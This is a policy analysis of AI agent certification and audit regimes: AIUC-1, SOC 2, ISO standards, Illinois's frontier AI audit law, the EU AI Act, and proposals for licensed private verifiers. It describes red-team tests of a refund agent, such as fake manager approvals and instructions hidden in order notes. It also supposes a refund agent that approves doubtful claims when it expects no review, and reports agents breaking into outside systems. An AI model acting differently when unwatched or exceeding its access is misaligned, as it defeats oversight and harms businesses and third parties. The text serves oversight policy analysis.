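The next test covers tool calls. A tester might pose as a customer and write that a manager has already approved $400, or hide an instruction in the notes attached to an order. The tester might also try to make the agent open a stranger's account. Separate tests cover invented facts, such as a returns policy that doesn't exist, and replies on subjects outside the agent's job, such as medical advice.

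The final report should record what counted as a pass, what failed, how the vendor fixed it and what risk remains. However, the published requirements and controls set no maximum rate of wrong refunds. One certified vendor might have aimed for one error in a thousand and another for one in a hundred, and a shop could learn this only by reading the reports. This makes it harder for buyers to compare products, which is one of the main attractions of a common standard. The shop must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In AIUC's illustration for banks, the institution makes that decision, not the assessor.

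Wrongly refused refunds receive less attention than wrongly paid ones. No requirement mentions them by name. A vendor could add them to its own list of risks, and the quarterly tests for customer-defined risk would then cover them. But buyers have little financial reason to ask for this, so many vendors probably won't add them.

A vendor might switch to a new base model the day after a quarterly test. AIUC-1 requires a named person to approve the change and the vendor to run its own tests before releasing it. But the next outside test could be three months away, and by then a business that handles 2,000 claims a day would have processed about 180,000 with an agent that no outsider had tested on the new model. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that institutions should reassess the affected parts when an agent's model, prompts or transaction limits change. A buyer could write the same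 condition into its contract.

### How much of AIUC-1 concerns alignment

The standard's full title refers to the security, safety and reliability of agents. Alignment is not in the title, and only a minority of the requirements bear on it. Several of the 51 could go in more than one group, but a rough sorting by main purpose gives these results:

- 18 concern policies, plans, records and disclosures. They include an acceptable-use policy, plans for responding to failures and a record of where data is processed.
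- 16 concern security and the protection of data or intellectual property.
- 12 concern the agent's conduct, including harmful, false or out-of-scope outputs and unauthorised actions.
- 3 concern monitoring and human intervention, and all of these are optional.
- 2 concern misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Safety paperwork is useful. For example, if an agent that issues refunds starts paying the wrong people, a plan that names who can shut it down will save money. But adopting such a plan does not itself change how the agent behaves.

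Even the 12 requirements on conduct are only partly about alignment. Two of them mainly limit the agent's tools and the systems it can reach, which would contain a misaligned agent without making it better aligned. The requirements closest to alignment are the outside tests of what the agent does when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives a customer or goes beyond its task.

Those tests could still miss the misaligned refund agent described earlier, which approves doubtful claims when its inputs suggest that no supervisor will look. Tool-call tests check for unauthorised actions, and a doubtful $60 refund is within the agent's authority. Testers could compare how the agent behaves when a review seems likely and when it seems unlikely, but certification doesn't require this.

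The two requirements on misuse cover the most serious harms to outsiders. The main evidence for meeting them is the base-model developer's own test results on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. So for a hospital that an attacker might reach through a retailer's agent, the agent's AIUC-1 certificate adds little to what the model developer has already reported about itself.

### What insurance adds

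AIUC describes its business as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. By September 2026 it had raised $40 million for a standard backed by insurance, according to Neely.

An example with invented numbers shows how insurance can encourage certification. A vendor promises to repay every wrong refund and insures itself against the cost. Its agent handles 730,000 claims a year, and the average wrong refund is $80. If uncertified agents make one such error in 500 claims and certified agents one in 1,000, certification reduces expected annual losses from $116,800 to $58,400. The insurer could then cut the annual premium by up to $58,400, which would more than cover a $40,000 certificate. For a vendor with a tenth as many claims, the cut would be at most $5,840, less than the certificate costs. Insurance would therefore put the most pressure to certify on vendors with the largest expected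 losses, as supporters of voluntary schemes want.

Insurers will find it hard to compare the failure rates of certified and uncertified agents. An insurer that covers only certified agents never sees how often uncertified ones fail, so it can't tell whether certification makes any difference. Small, frequent losses would reveal a pattern quickly, but vendors can usually bear those without insurance. The losses worth insuring are rare and large, and agents haven't been in use long enough to produce much data on them. UL's founders could study actual fires, but an insurer of AI agents has to set many of its first premiums by judgement.

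Insurance also covers only the losses named in the policy, up to a limit. Neely advises company directors to ask their AI vendors who insures them and what the insurer has excluded. The exclusions may be more informative than the certificate, because they show which risks the insurer would not cover at the price it quoted.

### Early certificates and the accountants' offering

Companies in several industries have obtained AIUC-1 certificates. ElevenLabs holds one for its voice agents. KPMG announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to have an AI capability certified. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November BlackLine called itself the first certified agent-based platform for financial operations.

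The first companies to be certified can advertise being first, which later applicants can't do. Continued growth in certification will depend on whether buyers start rejecting vendors without a certificate.

A partnership between AIUC and AICPA, the accountants' body, may help voluntary certification. In October 2026 they launched an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). They describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). On its *Audit & Assurance* page, AICPA presents it as auditors' answer to an "urgent demand".

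SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other. A SOC 2 report on the refund agent's vendor would cover matters such as who can log in to the servers that hold customers' addresses. It would not normally cover whether a customer can talk the agent into a $400 refund, which AIUC-1 tests. The commercial effect of pairing the two is probably more important. Purchasing departments already ask software vendors for SOC 2 reports, and a vendor that is paying for one audit may add a second more readily than it would start from nothing. If large buyers add a question about agents to their standard questionnaires, AIUC-1 could become unavoidable, as SOC 2 did, without any change in the law.

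The offering is too new to show whether this will happen. SOC 2, its older half, is also under revision. AICPA proposed new criteria on October 28 and is taking comments until mid-January, the Journal of Accountancy reports.

### Certificates for companies, auditors and agents

A vendor may display several certificates that sound alike. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* explains that under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, the company itself defines the management system and roles that the audit covers. The auditor doesn't test whether a refund agent can be tricked into paying the wrong person.

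A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, supplementing the general rules for certifiers of management systems. AIUC-1 auditors are accredited by AIUC instead. The two kinds of approval are easy to confuse because the same firms often hold both. Schellman, for example, was the first certifier that the US accreditor ANAB approved for ISO/IEC 42001, and it mentions this alongside its status as the first AIUC-1 auditor, though ANAB's approval covers only ISO/IEC 42001.

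The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, runs a public register called STAR for AI. The first level is a declaration rather than a certificate, because the provider answers a questionnaire about its own controls. The second level builds on ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

| Scheme | What it covers | What a shop learns about its refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | The vendor has a process for dealing with errors |
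| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify against 42001 | Nothing directly; the vendor's certifier works to common rules |
| STAR for AI | A provider's controls | Which controls the vendor says it has, with more evidence at the second level |
| SOC 2 | A service provider's information systems | How the vendor protects customers' data |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and the controls around it | How that agent performed under attack and in other tests |

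Sigman suggests that companies with a mature governance programme start with ISO/IEC 42001, and that those with strong technical safeguards but little formal governance start with AIUC-1. For a shop choosing a refund agent, AIUC-1 is the most informative of the five if the audit covered an agent set up like the one the shop will run.

Supporters of voluntary certification see competition between schemes as a strength. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing more audit standards can be "actively harmful" if the standards are inconsistent and companies ignore them, and calls for standing boards to oversee how auditing develops. The concern applies to agents, since a vendor that expects to fail one assessment can choose another and still advertise a certificate. But the five schemes in the table mostly cover different things, so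 for now the more likely problem is that buyers mistake one for another.

### The federal preference for voluntary measures

US federal policy on the most capable models has also favoured voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 relies on a testing framework that the government has not published. Confidentiality can stop developers from training models to pass particular tests, but it also prevents outsiders from judging what a pass means. The framework cannot yet serve as a standard for certification, because buyers and independent assessors cannot check a product against it.

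The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Its signatories accept four layers of control, but the Accord does not define the "independence" it expects of assessors and has no penalties for companies that fall short, which risk only embarrassment if the failure is discovered. Supporters can fairly say that companies will agree to stricter terms if they don't risk a fine, and that an accord is easier to revise than a statute. Both advantages apply at least as well to AIUC-1, which also has a consequence for failure. A vendor that stops its quarterly tests loses its certificate, and any customer whose contract requires one can then leave.

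### The firms that need not apply

The main objection to voluntary certification is that the firms with the most to hide can choose not to apply. A vendor that knows its agent leaks data can avoid both the fee and the embarrassment. A vendor can also choose which agents to certify, because an AIUC-1 audit covers particular agents and not everything the company sells. A company with one safe agent and one unsafe one could certify only the first and put the badge on its home page.

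Supporters answer that buyers will draw their own conclusions from a missing certificate. How much they can conclude depends on how many good vendors take part. If 40 of 100 agents would pass a perfectly accurate assessment but only 4 of them have certificates, then 36 of the 96 uncertified agents are still good. That is 38 per cent, barely below the 40 per cent a buyer would have assumed without any scheme. If 20 have certificates, the share falls to 25 per cent. It does not fall to about 6 per cent until 36 of the 40 are certified, and by then a buyer can safely treat a missing certificate as a warning.

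A voluntary scheme is weakest at the start, when customers can't tell a bad vendor from good ones that haven't applied yet. SOC 2 got past this stage because large customers asked every supplier for a report, not just those whose security they doubted. The AICPA offering gives AIUC-1 a plausible way to get past it too, among vendors that sell to large companies.

Voluntary certification would still miss some agents. Shops that buy on price alone and people who download free agents may never ask for a certificate. A fraudster who wants an agent to send deceptive messages would prefer one that no auditor has examined. A company that builds an agent for its own use has no customer who could insist on a certificate, however much damage the agent could do to outsiders.

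## The case for legally required audits

A legislature can require companies to open their records to an outside auditor, including companies that would never apply for a voluntary certificate. Illinois will require this of the largest model developers from 2028. The European Union's AI Act also imposes binding duties, but it lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess themselves.

### Why pressure from buyers may not be enough

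Pressure from buyers does little for strangers whom an agent harms, and courts can't make a company pay them more than it owns. Suppose a vendor worth $20 million sells an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of damage to strangers. Testing that costs $1 million a year would halve that chance, reducing expected damage by $2.5 million a year. But the vendor can't lose more than $20 million, so testing would reduce its own expected losses by only $100,000 a year. It will skip the tests even if it expects courts to hold it fully liable.

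The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986, and it is a standard argument for safety rules that apply before harm occurs. Another remedy is to make vendors insure against such losses, but that would also require a law.

Competition can push even wealthy companies the same way. Suppose two developers would each earn 100 from a new model. Careful checks cost each developer 10. If only one checks, it releases later and loses 15 in profit to its rival. Each unchecked release also costs both companies 8, because accidents reduce the public's trust in AI. The table shows what a developer earns in each case.

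| | Rival checks | Rival skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks | 90 | 67 |
| Developer skips checks | 107 | 84 |

Suppose two rival developers each decide whether to run safety checks, and skipping them earns a developer 17 more whatever the other does. Both therefore skip the checks and earn 84 each, although each would earn 90 if both checked. A promise to check doesn't change these payoffs, but a law would make checking more profitable than skipping if the expected penalty for skipping were more than 17.

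Events in September 2026 partly fit this pattern. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. But that month OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. No law required either step, so developers can evidently slow down voluntarily, at least after publicly embarrassing incidents involving their agents.

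The risk of antitrust lawsuits makes it harder for AI companies to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow its development of more capable models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea without making similar commitments. Within days, as Lau and colleagues recount, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies' coordination broke antitrust law. The lawsuit gives supporters of legislation one of their better arguments. Companies that each obey a statute have made no agreement with one another, so a legal duty would let them take precautions together without that risk.

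A company can also rewrite its promises. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. The company is candid about competitive pressure, but the clause also lets the least careful developer influence the standards of more careful ones.

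A private assessor sees only what its client agrees to show. The client can usually withhold the report, and it can keep selling the product even if the assessor refuses to certify it. A law can compel access, publication or a halt to sales, and a legislature can grant some of these powers without the others.

### Who must be audited in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but Illinois went further by adding a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI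 regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory owned by a large company isn't exempt just because its own revenue is low. The law also covers developers based outside Illinois if any part of the development, deployment or operation takes place there, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary.

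The Act affects agents only through their underlying models, and only if those models exceed the threshold. It does not cover a vendor that builds a refund agent on a rented model, or the shop that uses the agent.

The harms it addresses are also far larger than a wrong refund. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

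- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The second and third items describe what agents do, and the third is close to a definition of severe misalignment.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

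Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

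The audit checks compliance with these duties but does not require the auditor to test a model. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could wrongly suggest that the auditor must test the models. Edinger's (2026) *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* is closer to the law's text because it refers to audits of the models' "safety practices".

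Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test every new model's hacking skill and to add safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 70. A new model scores 65, and the developer releases it. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test, recorded the result and applied its own rule, but would not have to repeat the test or judge whether 70 was a sensible limit. If the developer had set the limit at 90, it could have released a model that scored 85 without extra safeguards and still passed its audit.

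Such an audit can still find serious problems. It would expose a developer that skipped an announced test to meet a launch date. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. If managers had overruled warnings about testing, a competent auditor would have a good chance of finding out. The Act separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

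The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. Until it does, two auditors could examine the same developer to very different depths and both comply.

### Independence, publication and penalties

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. Its report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year.

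The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and even note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary of the findings. The developer can first redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted version, so they would have trouble detecting whether a developer had cut too much.

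The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can face these penalties if it fails to have an audit, publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue, so an injured person gains no new right to sue.

A first fine of $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to be audited. If the figures in the example of the two developers were in millions of dollars, a developer would gain $17 million by skipping the checks. A bad audit report that customers, journalists and insurers can read may therefore deter companies more than the fine does.

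An unfavourable report does not stop a release. From January 1, 2027, when the Act takes effect, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and a developer that fails to file must pay $1,000 a day.

The framework duty begins on January 1, 2028, and the audit duty begins then or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The state's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2029. No audits have taken place yet, so nobody can say whether they improve safety.

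Incident reports will arrive earlier. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition covers only catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. During 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside computer systems without authorisation. The Act would not require a developer to report a similar break-in that injured nobody, caused less than $1 billion of damage and involved no such deception.

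### Europe's binding rules and self-assessment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to many more companies than the Illinois law, including those that sell or use agents. It sorts AI systems mainly by their intended purpose.

| Class | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; harmful manipulation | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
| High-risk | Screening job applicants; scoring people's credit; safety components of medical devices | The provider must meet detailed requirements and complete a conformity assessment before sale |
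| Transparency duties | Customer-service chatbots; deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Other systems | Spam filters | Few duties specific to AI |

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it under its own name, has to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must use suitable data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

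The EU AI Act lists eight areas in which AI systems usually count as high-risk. In seven of them, including employment, education, credit and policing, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality-management system, design process and documentation against the legal requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU rules. An agent that rejects thousands of job applicants can therefore carry the mark even if no outsider has examined it.

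The eighth area is biometrics, such as remote identification by face. A provider that fully applies the relevant official standards can choose between self-assessment and a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority. If the standards don't exist or the provider applies only part of them, it must use a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts mostly follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law, which often already involves a notified body.

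The duties are mandatory even when providers assess their own compliance. National authorities can demand the documentation, order a provider to correct its system or take it off the market, and impose fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, even if no independent assessor had to approve its product. Illinois, by contrast, requires an outside assessment but sets a small fine.

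### How official standards work in Europe

A requirement such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" is too vague to test against. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards that fill in the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers.

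For a hiring agent, a harmonised standard might specify how to measure error rates for different groups of applicants. If the provider followed it, an authority that doubted the agent's accuracy would need evidence to overcome the presumption of conformity. A provider that used its own method would have to show that the method met the law's requirements. Following ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 does not create this presumption, because the Commission has not recognised either as a harmonised standard under the Act.

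CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline in 2025, which left companies facing legal duties without the standards meant to explain them. The "digital omnibus" changes of 2026 then postponed most of the high-risk rules. The rules for the eight listed areas now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025.

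### Where agents fit under the EU's rules

The AI Act has no separate class for agents. The clothing shop's refund agent would normally fall under the transparency rules, so its vendor would have to make sure customers knew they were dealing with an AI. The high-risk requirements for logging, human oversight and accuracy would not apply, even if the shop raised the agent's refund limit from $100 to $5,000, because its purpose would be the same. This is a serious weakness, because the damage an agent can cause depends heavily on its permissions.

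A change of purpose, however, can make the shop responsible for the system. If the shop told its refund agent to screen job applicants as well, the agent would probably become high-risk. The shop would then count as its provider and take on the duties that come with that role, including the conformity assessment. Such a change would have required a development project with traditional software, but an agent may need only one new paragraph of instructions, and the manager who writes it may not realize that the company's legal position has changed.

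A provider must also repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Changing the base model could count as one if the provider did not plan for the change in the first assessment and the change affects compliance with the requirements.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses systemic risk. Unlike the Illinois audit, the Act requires tests of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can run the tests itself, but a voluntary code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators in many cases. The developer doesn't need a certificate or licence to release the model, but the Commission can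 evaluate it and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

### Congress and the power to stop a release

The United States has no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill that would require safety reviews. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection blocked passage without a recorded vote, so it is weak evidence of how many senators would support the bill.

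There were other discouraging signs for supporters. That same morning, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that negotiators might not even be able to introduce a joint bill before the November election. AI executives were at the White House that day to sign a voluntary accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) noted that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. By then industry leaders were themselves asking for rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their increasingly urgent warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington.

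The federal proposals differ in what they would let the government do with a dangerous model. An earlier Warner bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding contrasts this with the executive order of June 2026, under which companies may choose to offer a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. But the bill would not require the government's approval or compel a developer to fix anything, so a developer could release a model on schedule even if the agency had found that it could break into hospitals' computers.

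A draft by Senate negotiators went further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws. If such a bill passed, the federal government would gain a power that Illinois lacks, but Illinois might lose its audits before the first one was due. Other federal bills would license private verifiers instead.

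In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate panel that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. Two years later, when a senator asked him about a European-style system of prior approval, he said it would be "disastrous". Anthropic was wary of advance control from the start. In a July 2024 letter on SB 1047, a California safety bill, it asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred and to rely more on penalties afterwards. In 2025 it proposed a national requirement for large developers to publish their safety frameworks, with no approval of individual releases.

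Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about state laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a disclosure law that Morrison Foerster names as one of the models for the Illinois Act. OpenAI asked California to accept companies' federal agreements or their commitment to the EU's code in place of separate state duties. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 each company offered embedded access to outside evaluators. That access would help evaluators find a dangerous model, but the company would still decide whether to release it.

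### Enforcement without an audit law

States can also act under general laws not written for AI. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. California contends that the attack was a foreseeable result, but a court has yet to decide whether it was.

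Such a suit can achieve some of what supporters want from an audit law. A company that defends itself in court normally has to hand over relevant internal documents, so the state may learn more than it would from an Illinois auditor's redacted report. A judge can also order a company to change its conduct. According to Lau and colleagues, Florida has asked for an order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

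But litigation is a poor substitute for routine checks. California's case came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. The case concerns one company and one set of events, so it won't show whether other developers have the same weakness. The court must also decide which safeguards would have been reasonable, with few accepted standards to guide it. An audit law could supply some of that guidance. For example, if several developers had published frameworks that required them to isolate agents during testing, a state could use those frameworks to argue that isolation was normal practice.

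Legally required audits and liability can operate together. The Illinois Act adds to a developer's duties under other laws and provides no safe harbour, so a developer with a perfect audit report could still be sued for harm its model caused.

### Cost, outdated rules and the advantage of size

In Illinois, only companies with revenue above $500 million must pay for audits, which weakens the most familiar objection to compulsory audits, their cost. A $5 million audit would take at most 1 per cent of such a company's revenue. Developers also pay the state's costs of running the scheme. The audits should not delay new products much, because they are annual and releases do not depend on them.

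Cost matters much more if a legislature extends audits to every vendor of agents, because the fee could drive the smallest out of the market. The EU addresses this by reserving the heaviest duties for high-risk purposes, letting most providers assess themselves and setting lower maximum fines for small companies. This compromise is reasonable when harm grows with a company's sales, but it works less well for agents that a small company could build on a rented model and give access to critical systems.

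Critics also warn that technical rules age quickly. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model might fall below Illinois's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The state's annual reports can recommend changes to the Act, but the legislature would have to pass them. In the EU, the Commission can adjust its threshold for models and add uses to the high-risk list without a new law.

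Supporters reply that the tests can stay out of the statute. Illinois puts them in each developer's framework, which the company must review at least once a year. The tests can then change as quickly as the technology, but the developer decides how demanding they are. The EU leaves the details to standards bodies, which gives companies less freedom to set their own limits, but when those bodies were late, the legal duties were delayed too. Neither Illinois nor the EU has yet found a way to keep demanding tests up to date while meeting legal deadlines.

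The last objection is that regulation favours large firms, which can afford compliance departments and send staff to the committees that write standards. The Illinois audit requirement does the opposite, because its revenue threshold exempts developers until they are large. Freeman Mathis & Gary report that some industry groups still object to it. Differences between states may be a bigger burden. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, which will be easier to handle for developers with many lawyers than for those with few.

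Illinois law offers a partial remedy for duplicate audits. If a federal law or guidance document sets audit and incident-reporting requirements at least as strict as the state's, Illinois can designate it, and developers that comply with it will count as complying with the corresponding Illinois requirements. This would spare companies a second audit without lowering the standard, but only if the federal government adopts such rules first.

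Exempting smaller companies also reduces safety. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model above the threshold must publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents. It doesn't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even if its model is as capable as those of its largest rivals.

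## The case for state-approved private verifiers

Illinois lets developers set their own safety limits, and the EU waits for standards committees to fill in the details. Under a third approach, the government decides what result companies should achieve and approves private assessors, who compete to find good ways of checking for it. Each company picks an approved assessor, much as it would pick an accountant. American lawmakers call these assessors independent verification organisations (IVOs). California passed a law about them in September 2026, and two federal texts would license them.

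### Three versions of the idea

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the original proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which builds on a paper they published in 2019. They argue that governments have the authority to regulate AI but lack the expertise and speed, while AI companies have the expertise but can't credibly regulate themselves. They propose that the government license private regulators and set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. England and Wales already regulate lawyers in a roughly similar way, with a public board that oversees several approved regulators.

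Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, but would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly.

The non-profit organisation Fathom turned the idea into a legislative campaign. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary scheme in which a state sets goals after hearing from the public, and licensed IVOs work out technical criteria for meeting them. Companies that pass receive a "gold standard" seal. Fathom treats legal protection as an optional further incentive that a state could add.

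Whether participation is compulsory or voluntary changes how verifiers compete. If every company needs a verifier, a strict one can lose clients only to its rivals. In a voluntary scheme, clients can also go without one, so the reward for taking part has to outweigh the inconvenience of a demanding assessment.

### From approval to withdrawal

Suppose a state decided that no more than one in 10,000 payments made by AI agents should be unauthorised. A full scheme for checking this would have five stages.

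1. Approval. A would-be verifier shows the state its methods, its staff's qualifications and its sources of income. The state asks whether those methods would reveal an agent that missed the target.
2. Choice. The vendor of the clothing shop's refund agent compares the approved verifiers. One sends agents 50,000 invented claims, and another monitors real payments for three months.
3. Assessment. The chosen verifier examines the agent and tells the vendor what to fix.
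4. Reporting. The verifier gives its findings to the vendor and the state, and the public sees at least a summary.
5. Withdrawal. The verifier cancels the certificate of an agent that no longer meets the target. The state cancels its approval of a verifier that certifies bad agents or loses its independence.

The legislature doesn't have to decide whether verifiers should test an agent on invented claims or monitor it live. If monitoring catches more errors, verifiers can switch to it without waiting for a new statute. Fathom's main argument is that this lets standards change as fast as the technology.

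The state can supervise verifiers by their results only if failures are common enough to measure. Suppose the target rate is one unauthorised payment in 10,000. If agents approved by one verifier make 200,000 payments, the state should expect about 20 unauthorised ones, and if it finds 60, it has good reason to investigate. Catastrophes provide far less evidence. Suppose the target is a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 per developer, and a poor verifier's ten clients each run a risk ten times as high. The probability that none of them has a catastrophe in ten years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The state would therefore have to judge that verifier by its methods, which requires much of the expertise that private verifiers were meant to supply.

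### The safe harbour in early versions of SB 813

California's SB 813 originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep client records, until its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with an AI proposal. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the bill's legal protection shrank from one version to the next.

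In the first AI version, the attorney general would have approved private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used proof of certification to defeat the claim, as an affirmative defence. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could overcome by proving that it hadn't. This gave developers much less protection, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway. By January 2026, the presumption had been removed too.

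The attraction for developers was certainty about liability. Courts have few accepted standards for judging whether an AI developer was careful, so a company can spend heavily on safety and still not know whether a jury will think it did enough. With a safe harbour, the company knows in advance. It also has a reason to let outsiders examine its work, which a certification seal alone might not give it.

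Critics objected that a private body paid by the developer could in effect settle an injured person's case before the injury happened. To illustrate the danger, suppose a large developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident for which it would owe $300 million, so its expected liability is $6 million. Precautions costing $1 million would halve that chance. The developer takes them, and its expected cost falls to $4 million ($1 million for the precautions and $3 million in liability).

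Suppose that a $2 million certificate gives the developer a full safe harbour from liability. The developer buys it and then has no financial reason to take any precaution the verifier doesn't require, so safety depends on the verifier's criteria. If the verifier requires the same precautions the developer would take under liability, the risk is unchanged, but the victims bear the loss. If it doesn't, expected harm rises from $3 million to $6 million a year.

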